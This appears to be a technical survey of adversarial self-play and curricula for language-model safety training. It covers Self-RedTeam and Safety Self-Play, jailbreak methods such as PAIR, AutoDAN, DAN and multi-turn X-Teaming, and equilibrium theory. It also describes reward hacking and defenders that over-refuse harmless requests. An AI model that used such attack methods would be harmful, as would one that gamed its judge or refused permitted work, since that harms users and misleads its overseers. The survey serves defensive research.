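# Adversarial Self-Play and Curriculum Learning for Language Model Alignment

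## What self-play, red teaming and curricula mean in language model training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. The pretrained model captures a great deal of information but doesn't behave consistently. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions, or insult the person who asked. Alignment, in the narrow sense engineers use, is the further training that makes the model helpful and stops it from assisting with harm.

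Most alignment training uses a fixed set of prompts gathered beforehand. Adversarial self-play and curriculum learning, which are both older than language models, change which examples the model sees as training goes on. In adversarial self-play, an attacker model learns to write prompts that make a defender model misbehave, while the defender learns to resist them. One model can play both roles. In curriculum learning, a schedule orders the examples, usually with the easy ones first.

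### The alignment training loop

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides into three phases. First, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. Second, they sample two answers from the model for each prompt, ask people which is better, and use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The fitting assumes, following the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Third, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

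A reward model is one kind of judge. A classifier that detects harmful text can do the same job, and so can a second language model with a written rubric. Whatever the judge, it is reliable only on text like the text its makers fitted it to, and a model that trains hard against it will drift towards answers that score well without being good (reward hacking). Training therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of the first phase. The quantity to maximise is

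$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer from the model in training $\pi_\theta$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty also keeps answers varied, since without it the model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

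Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The expression above has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference data:

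$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The collection $\mathcal{D}$ now holds prompts, each with such a pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The fraction in $s_\theta$ measures how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two implicit rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that probability is high. Each training step raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighting a pair more heavily the more wrongly the model currently ranks it. In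 tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions.

### Why a fixed prompt set runs out

Both formulas take every prompt from $\mathcal{D}$, which in ordinary practice stays fixed during training. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the model learns to prefer the better answer. Before the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half. Once the implicit reward of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by 4, the weight is about 0.02 and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. Reinforcement learning can lose its training signal in a similar way. Many current algorithms compare each answer with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so a prompt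 gives no signal if every answer succeeds or every answer fails.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this in mathematics, not alignment. They trained one model to prove formal theorems while another wrote practice problems for it. When they froze the problem-writer, the prover soon learned all it could from its problems. People can always write more prompts, but this is slow. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that methods that don't need human-labelled answers only shift the bottleneck to the supply of good questions.

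Safety training has a further problem, because its prompts stand in for people who adapt. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI report on automated attacks, that collections of attacks are small enough for a model to overfit quickly to their patterns, while an adversary who tries something else can still succeed. A low failure rate on the collection is then weak evidence of how the model will handle the next attack. This argument for a learning attacker comes from people who built one, and how much such an attacker adds over a large and varied fixed set has to be tested.

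### Attacking a frozen model, then patching it

The older way of finding new failures is red teaming. The term comes from American military simulations of the 1960s, which aimed to anticipate Soviet threats (*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2024). For language models, it first meant people typing attacks by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 such attacks on models from the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

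Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated red teaming. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When Perez and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as its reward, the rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of the questions in that run contained the same word, because the attacker had settled on one pattern that worked and the reward did not favor finding others. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original attacker model, the questions were about as difficult and diverse as those written by paid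 human adversaries.

Perez and colleagues proposed ways to fix failures after finding them, but mostly did not carry out these repairs. Developers could delete the offending text from the training data, block certain phrases, or train the target to make its bad replies less likely. The researchers also suggested training the attacker and target together to find and fix failures repeatedly.

That suggestion addresses the main complaint against the attack-then-patch routine. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker trained on a frozen model overfits to weaknesses that the next patch removes, and that the defender always trails the latest attack. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model as both attacker and defender.

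### Measuring attacks and refusals

Most attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its content rules, for instance by rewording a forbidden request or presenting it as fiction. In a prompt injection, an attacker uses text from an untrusted source to try to make the model follow instructions that its developer or user did not give. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the user types it to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it appears in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or tool output. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that act through software, because one planted sentence can redirect a whole task.

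The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, so this rate rises with the number of tries. If each independent try works 5% of the time, ten tries break a case about 40% of the time. Two success rates are comparable only when the attackers had similar budgets and the judges agree on what counts as harm. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and if a classifier misses a kind of harm, the model will be scored as safe against it.

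A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Results therefore also need to include over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refuses everything gets the worst possible score on this measure. Both measures are needed because a model that never refuses would have no over-refusal, however many harmful requests it answered.

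The same problem arises during training, because a defender that sees only attacks does best by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore give their attacker harmless seed prompts as well as harmful ones. For example, a request for a program that deletes government files is paired with a request for one that reads public files. The attacker makes the harmless request look suspicious, and the defender loses reward if it refuses. Wallace and colleagues use an equivalent safeguard for agents, rewarding them for completing the original task as well as for resisting the injection. An agent that stopped at the first odd sentence would not complete the task.

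### Self-play and curricula before language models

Self-play began with checkers. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. It could play both sides of the board, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. One version, Alpha, adjusted its formula for scoring positions as it played. Its opponent, Beta, kept its formula fixed during a game and adopted Alpha's once Alpha proved stronger. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before the handover, so that a lucky win would not promote a worse formula. He also found that bad play by the opponent distorted learning, because the program treated gains from the opponent's mistakes as the result of its own judgement.

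AlphaZero, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known descendant. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started from databases of Go games, but AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) reports, became stronger than the leading programs in all three. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, so it did not win by brute calculation. These successes depended on games having definite rules and a definite goal, which make the winner clear. Samuel chose checkers partly for this reason. Conversation lacks such rules and goals, so when language models play each other, a judge has to decide who won, and the judge can be wrong.

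In checkers both players have the same task. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave them different ones. An agent called Alice acts in a simulated environment and then stops, and a second agent, Bob, must undo or repeat what Alice did. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma\,t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

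where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ becomes all the time that Alice left over. Alice thus gains when Bob is slow but pays for each step of her own, and her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first and then held him back, since he never met a long journey. An Alice that learned began with easy tasks and moved on to harder ones. For language models the task-setter becomes a creator, which writes prompts, and Bob becomes a solver, which answers them. The method called eva, for one, applies this division to general requests.

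In curriculum learning, people choose the order of the training examples. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, trace the idea back at least to 1993 work on teaching grammar to a small network. They define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that starts by giving more weight to easy examples and grows steadily more diverse until it matches the full training set. In one experiment, a network learning to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles did best when it spent the first half of the permitted training time only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training on both sets mixed from the start gave a significantly worse result, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing more examples.

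In another experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a small language model first on text containing only the 5,000 most common words, then added 5,000 at a time up to 20,000. The average log-rank of the correct next word (lower is better) was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Easy examples can also help because they are cleaner, regardless of their order. In a toy classification task, dropping the examples that fell on the wrong side of the ideal boundary cut the error from 17.1% to 16.3% without any ordering. It is similarly unclear whether any benefit from staged preference training, which orders pairs of answers from easy to hard, comes from the order or from cleaner data.

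### How an opponent can supply a curriculum

Bengio and colleagues set the pace of their schedules arbitrarily, which they saw as a weakness. They suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its ability, neither too easy nor too hard. Alice's reward has roughly this effect without a schedule, because she has to set harder tasks as Bob improves. An attacker can do the same for a defender. In Wallace and colleagues' scheme, each improvement in the defender forces the attacker to find stronger attacks, which become harder training data. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise see the value of attacker-defender play mainly in the hard cases it generates, which standard training may miss.

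This happens only under certain conditions. Alice looks for the simplest task Bob can't do because each step she takes reduces her reward. An attacker rewarded for any success has no such incentive to keep its attacks just beyond the defender's ability. It may repeat one trick, as the attacker in Perez et al. did against a fixed target, or become so strong that the defender always fails and learns nothing. A curriculum in Bengio's sense also keeps the easy examples as it adds hard ones, whereas an attacker that moves on to new attacks removes the old ones from the defender's training. Unless the designers store those old attacks, the defender can lose the ability to resist them.

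## One model as both attacker and defender

Liu and colleagues first posted Self-RedTeam in June 2025 and published it, with revised figures, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It uses a single set of weights for both players, and only the instruction determines whether the model attacks or defends. Liu and colleagues chose this design partly to save memory, since a second model could double the amount that training needs. They also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots without an outside opponent.

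### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of seed prompts. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half benign, from WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training. Half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones go to the attacker. The rest go to the defender unaltered, so that it trains on plain requests as well as disguised ones.

The attacker is instructed to rewrite a harmful seed as a stealthier request for the same thing, and a benign one as a request that only looks suspicious. It writes its reasoning and then the finished prompt, each enclosed in tags. Only the finished prompt goes to the defender, which is the same model under a different instruction. The defender also reasons before it answers. Each player's reasoning is hidden from the other player and from the judge, so the defender isn't penalized for harmful text in its reasoning.

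The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether that answer is a refusal. These labels determine both players' rewards. The update changes the shared weights to make well-rewarded attacks and answers more likely, and the next batch uses the new weights in both roles. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. A full run took roughly two to four hours on four H200 processors.

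### The rewards

The central reward has one term for harm and one for refusal. Let $h$, $q$ and $f$ equal 1 if the judge finds a harmful answer, a harmful prompt and a refusal respectively, and 0 if not. The defender's game reward is then

$$R_D^{\text{game}}=r_{\text{harm}}\,(1-2h)+r_{\text{refusal}}\,s,\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } f=q\\ -1 & \text{if } f\neq q\end{cases}$$

and the attacker's is $R_A^{\text{game}}=-R_D^{\text{game}}$, which makes the game zero-sum. The constants $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ set the size of each term. The defender earns the refusal term by refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. With both constants set to 1, the main outcomes are:

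| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives the harmful content | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Responds harmlessly without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point on an even mix of prompts, while a perfect defender averages 2, so blanket refusal isn't optimal. The scheme still favours caution, because answering a harmful request scores 4 points less than refusing it, while refusing a benign request scores only 2 less than answering it. If the defender can't tell which kind of request it faces, and the probability that the request is harmful is $p$, refusing scores $2p$ on average and answering scores $2-4p$, so refusing is better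 once $p$ exceeds one third.

None of the three labels measures quality. A dull or unhelpful answer to a benign request earns the same +2 as an excellent one, as long as it is harmless and not a refusal.

Two further terms shape behaviour. Both players gain $r_{\text{format}}$ if the program can separate their reasoning from their answer, and lose it otherwise. The attacker also gains $r_{\text{revision}}$ if its rewritten prompt gets the same harmful or benign label as the seed, and loses that amount if the label changes:

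$$R_D=R_D^{\text{game}}\pm r_{\text{format}},\qquad R_A=-R_D^{\text{game}}\pm r_{\text{format}}\pm r_{\text{revision}}$$

The revision term is needed because the refusal term depends on the rewritten prompt's label, not the seed's. In the worked example, a harmful prompt can earn the attacker +2 and a benign one no more than 0. Without the revision term, the attacker would therefore turn every benign seed into a harmful request, and the defender would lose the harmless examples that keep it from refusing everything. However, the revision term depends only on the label, so an attacker that swapped one harmful topic for another would still earn it, even though it is instructed to stay on topic.

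Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game without the shaping terms, a defender at a Nash equilibrium would answer every prompt safely by the judge's standard.

### Why each role has its own average

Reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't use raw rewards. It makes an output more likely if the output did better than a baseline and less likely if it did worse, and the difference is called the advantage. Self-RedTeam calculates an advantage for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at a time:

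$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})},\qquad \hat A_{P,t}=\frac{A_{P,t}-\operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P)+\epsilon}$$

Here $P$ is the role, $t$ is the token's position in the text $y_P$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, with $\beta$ set to 0.01. In the second formula, the mean and standard deviation come from the same role only, so the program compares attacks with attacks and answers with answers.

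If the defender earns +2 in eight of ten games, −2 in one, and 0 in one for refusing a benign request, its average is 1.4 and the attacker's is −1.4, leaving aside the penalty and the shaping terms. Pooling the two roles would give an average of 0, so the needless refusal, which scores 0 for both, would not change either role's behavior. Measured against each role's own average, the refusal counts as −1.4 for the defender, which becomes less likely to repeat it, and +1.4 for the attacker, which becomes more likely to provoke another.

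Liu and colleagues call this separation critical but give no figures for a run without it. Results from ordinary games support their claim. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker. With a separate baseline for each role, the model's average on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. Without separate baselines, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score fell from 44% to 40%. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a single output receives both players' rewards. It proves that if the program normalises those rewards together, the updates cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the game. Self-RedTeam avoids that particular failure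 because its attacks and answers are different texts.

### Results against the untrained models

Liu and colleagues trained five models. Three were different sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the fourth was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. These four had already been through ordinary safety training. The fifth was an "abliterated" copy of the Llama model, meaning its tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives percentages before and after training with the full method, which includes some supervised data.

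| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 51.7 → 33.0 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 54.0 → 23.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
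| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 93.7 → 39.6 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The WildJailbreak test consists of disguised harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks in which a user asks the model to play a character without rules. AlpacaEval 2 measures conversational quality by how often another model picks the tested model's answers over those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Every model became much harder to attack, but none became secure. The largest Qwen model still answered more than a third of the disguised requests. The improvement of "up to 95%" that Liu and colleagues headline matches results on plain harmful requests, where failure rates were already low. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from answering 6.3% of them to 0.3% on one test. On WildJailbreak, the four models with earlier safety training improved by 38% to 68%.

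These results could overstate the gains, because the seeds and the WildJailbreak test come from different parts of the same dataset, and because WildGuard both supplied the training reward and scored some of the tests. Liu and colleagues checked whether the second problem mattered by training Qwen2.5-7B with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, as judge. Attack success on WildJailbreak, as scored by WildGuard, was then 44.1%, lower than the 48.9% after training with WildGuard, so the gains do not come only from learning WildGuard's quirks.

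### Attacks that adapt to the model

Those tests use fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that search for weaknesses in the specific model being tested. Two of them are PAIR, which has a second language model repeatedly rewrite a jailbreak based on the target's replies, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. On Qwen2.5-7B, training cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. Classifiers other than WildGuard scored these attacks, which is further evidence against overfitting to the judge.

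The third method, X-Teaming, spreads an attack over a conversation. One model plans how to approach the forbidden topic through questions that each seem innocent, and another carries out the plan over three turns. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 88% before training and 80% after. The rate fell from 76% to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 62% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the drop from 88% to 80% amounts to four of them. The result is probably weak because each Self-RedTeam game lasts one turn, so the defender is never trained against an attack that builds up gradually.

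Later work applies self-play to attacks of that kind. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender on sequences of prompts, using small sets of weights added to a frozen base model. On a Qwen model, the defender cut attack success by 68.3% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and by 52.6% on WildJailbreak. On a DeepSeek model, each role improved significantly in only one of six comparisons, so the approach doesn't yet work reliably across model families.

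### Hidden reasoning, supervised data and what they cost

On the four models with earlier safety training, the game alone cut attack success on WildJailbreak more than the full method did, but it made all five models worse at conversation. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in supervised training on 30,000 examples, half of them benign WildJailbreak prompts and half from HelpSteer3, a general-purpose dataset. The original model wrote the answers. In a fresh session, it then wrote reasoning that could have led to each answer, so that the examples matched the format of the game. The table shows the effects of this data and of the hidden reasoning separately.

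| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Game with hidden reasoning | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Game with hidden reasoning and supervised data | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Game without either | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 67.5 | 98.4 | 24.7 |
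| Game with hidden reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 |
| Game with hidden reasoning and supervised data | 21.4 | 93.6 | 21.4 |
| Game without either | 2.4 | 52.8 | 23.3 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, the supervised data restored conversational quality but raised attack success by ten percentage points. The version with neither hidden reasoning nor supervised data lost no conversational quality, and it resisted these attacks better than the full method. Most of the damage that the supervised data repairs therefore seems to come from training the model to reason in the new format, not from the game itself. For this model, hidden reasoning and supervised data together raised compliance with harmless requests by about two points.

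Hidden reasoning matters much more on Llama. Without it, the trained model answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Attacks on it succeeded 2.4% of the time, largely because it refused anything suspicious. It still complied with 98.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of plainly worded questions that sound dangerous, so a test of over-refusal without disguised prompts would have missed the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning helps the model judge when to refuse. It also made the attacks more varied.

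Even the full method made models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about format and length, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 69.3% and Qwen2.5-14B from 80.4% to 74.3%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Over-refusal may also be worse than Liu and colleagues found. They measured 96.0% compliance on XSTest for the trained Qwen2.5-7B, but the developers of AdvGame, a rival method, measured 82.8% in a re-test quoted in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

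### Safety Self-Play and the replay of past failures

Self-RedTeam trains on each batch of attacks and then discards it, so its defender may forget how to handle earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model in both roles but keeps a store of past failures.

The judge is a language model that gives each answer a score $S$ from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards are

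$$r^{\text{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r^{\text{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}$$

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so one player's gain is again the other's loss. Unlike WildGuard's yes-or-no labels, the score gives partial credit. A role fails if its reward is below 0.5. The program stores the attacker's harmful goal when the attacker fails, and the successful attack when the defender fails. Each collection settles at around 80 items.

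Once both collections are large enough, training mixes replayed items with new games. To choose what to replay, Wang and colleagues use an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way to balance known weak points against items the model has rarely tried. The priority of item $i$ is

$$U_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on the item, $n_i$ is the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the collection, and $c$ is $\sqrt2$. The first term favors bad failures and the second favors neglected ones. With 80 items, an attack that still succeeds completely after three replays has a priority of $1+1.48=2.48$. A milder failure that the model has never replayed has $0.75+2.96=3.71$ and goes first. After each replay the program updates the reward, and it removes the item if the reward has reached 0.5.

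Because the score has only five points, stored items can only have a reward of 0 or 0.25. The first term therefore varies little, and the rule mostly picks whatever the model has replayed least. Training and testing also treat a score of 3 differently. Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as a successful attack in their tests, but in training a score of 3 gives the defender a reward of exactly 0.5. Such an attack never enters the store, and a stored attack is removed as solved if its score falls to 3.

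The reported attack success rates after Safety Self-Play training are very low. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR fell from 80.4% to 2.4% and the DAN jailbreaks from 92.4% to 1.3%. On Llama3-8B, PAIR fell from 68.2% to 2.2%. Results were weaker on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, where PAIR still succeeded 6.7% of the time. PAIR succeeds against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 80.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests but only 30.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues', so the two groups' attacks or judges must differ greatly. The results therefore don't establish that Safety Self-Play is several times better than Self-RedTeam.

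Most of the improvement doesn't depend on replay. Without the store, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 5.5%, far below the original 80.4%. Replaying stored items at random lowered it to 4.5%, and choosing them with the upper-confidence-bound rule lowered it to 2.4%. On Mistral3-8B, random replay did slightly better than the rule against three of the six attacks. The training curves are the clearest evidence that the store helps. Without it, the two players' rewards oscillated around 0.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to each role adapting to its latest opponent and forgetting earlier ones. With the store, both rewards tended to rise. The rewards within a single game add up to 1, so both can rise only because each role is also improving on its own stored failures.

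Safety Self-Play reduces general ability more than Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 84.8% to 78.0%. The reward also does nothing to discourage needless refusals, because all 5,000 training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the full reward. On OR-Bench, a set of safe requests that models tend to reject, the trained models refused 24% to 25% of the time, less than with four other defences. Wang and colleagues don't give the rate for the untrained models, so it is unclear how many of those refusals the training added.

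## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees, and the effect of shared weights

Liu and colleagues justify Self-RedTeam with a theorem about where training would end if it worked perfectly. That endpoint is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They prove that a defender at this point answers every prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. Critics accept the proof but object that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy the theorem, and that a single model playing both roles may not challenge itself much.

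### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified game. The attacker picks a prompt $y_A$, the defender gives an answer $y_D$, and the judge assigns the pair a reward $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender tries to raise the average reward $V$ and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}V,\qquad V=\sum_{y_A,\,y_D}r(y_A,y_D)\,\pi_D(y_D\mid y_A)\,\pi_A(y_A)$$

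The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ is a probability distribution over prompts, and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ gives a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If the pair $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $r(y_A,\pi_D^*(y_A))\ge 0$ for every prompt $y_A$.

The proof relies on the defender's option to refuse, which scores 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because otherwise it would switch to refusing. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, which would lower the defender's average to −1. The pair would therefore not be at equilibrium.

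This argument assumes that a refusal scores at least zero, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic because most reward models rate helpfulness as well as harm. It also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites a given seed prompt, and training penalizes it for straying from the reference model, so the defender could still respond unsafely to prompts the attacker would never write.

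Training must also reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee this. They point out that the defender's harmlessness rate settled near 100% in training, but that rate measures success against its own attacker. WildJailbreak's attacks still often succeeded against the defender. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so a defender at equilibrium can still produce any harm the judge misses.

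### A defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) objects that very different defenders satisfy the theorem. The table shows the simplified game with one harmful and one benign prompt, where a helpful answer to the benign prompt scores 1.

| Defender | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Complies with everything | −1 | +1 |
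| Refuses the harmful prompt, answers the benign one | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful prompt. A defender that refuses everything and one that tells harmful prompts from benign ones both score 0, which is the most any defender can score against this attacker. The attacker can't do better by switching to the benign prompt, because the first defender would still score 0 and the second would gain a point. Both defenders are therefore at equilibrium with this attacker, even though the one that refuses everything is useless.

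*Reflections and Fragments* proves the same result for multi-turn conversations. Its authors include La Malfa and his colleagues and two of Self-RedTeam's developers, so the two groups no longer dispute this part of the criticism. The paper proposes a different goal, which is to find the defender with the best worst-case result on benign conversations among those that never fail on a malicious one.

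The degenerate solution of refusing everything is attractive only when benign prompts are rare. In the table, telling harmful and benign prompts apart scores one point more than refusing everything on each benign prompt, so if 2% of prompts are benign, the average advantage is only 0.02. Safety Self-Play is the extreme case because it trains only on harmful goals.

A stricter definition of equilibrium also excludes the useless defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best available answer to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. Refusing the benign prompt in the table fails this test because answering it would score 1.

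The stricter definition also closes a gap in the original guarantee. Because a language model samples its answers, Liu and colleagues' argument shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. A defender that answered some prompt harmfully one time in ten, and scored 0.5 the other nine times, would average 0.35 and pass. Subgame perfection requires every answer the defender might give to be safe. Training still needs benign prompts under this definition, because it can only correct answers to prompts the defender receives. Half of the prompts in Wen and colleagues' reinforcement learning are benign.

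### Whether Self-RedTeam's rewards prevent it

Self-RedTeam also trains on benign seeds, and its rewards differ from those in the theorem. With both reward constants set to 1, refusing everything is not an equilibrium. The defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful prompt and 0 for refusing a benign one. An attacker facing a defender that always refuses would do best to send benign prompts, and the defender would then gain 2 points per game by answering them.

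A defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one harmlessly gets the maximum score of 2 each time. Any defender at equilibrium must match that score on every prompt the attacker can send, because otherwise the attacker would switch to a prompt where the defender scores lower. La Malfa and colleagues' objection is correct for the simplified game but doesn't apply to the rewards Liu and colleagues used in training.

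That conclusion assumes that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Liu and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they try to connect the theorem to their training method. They treat "must not refuse benign queries" as a constraint on the defender and write that the guarantee applies unchanged. But their proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the constraint forbids. The argument still works if some defender that meets the constraint can answer every prompt safely, but such a defender has to recognise which prompts to refuse.

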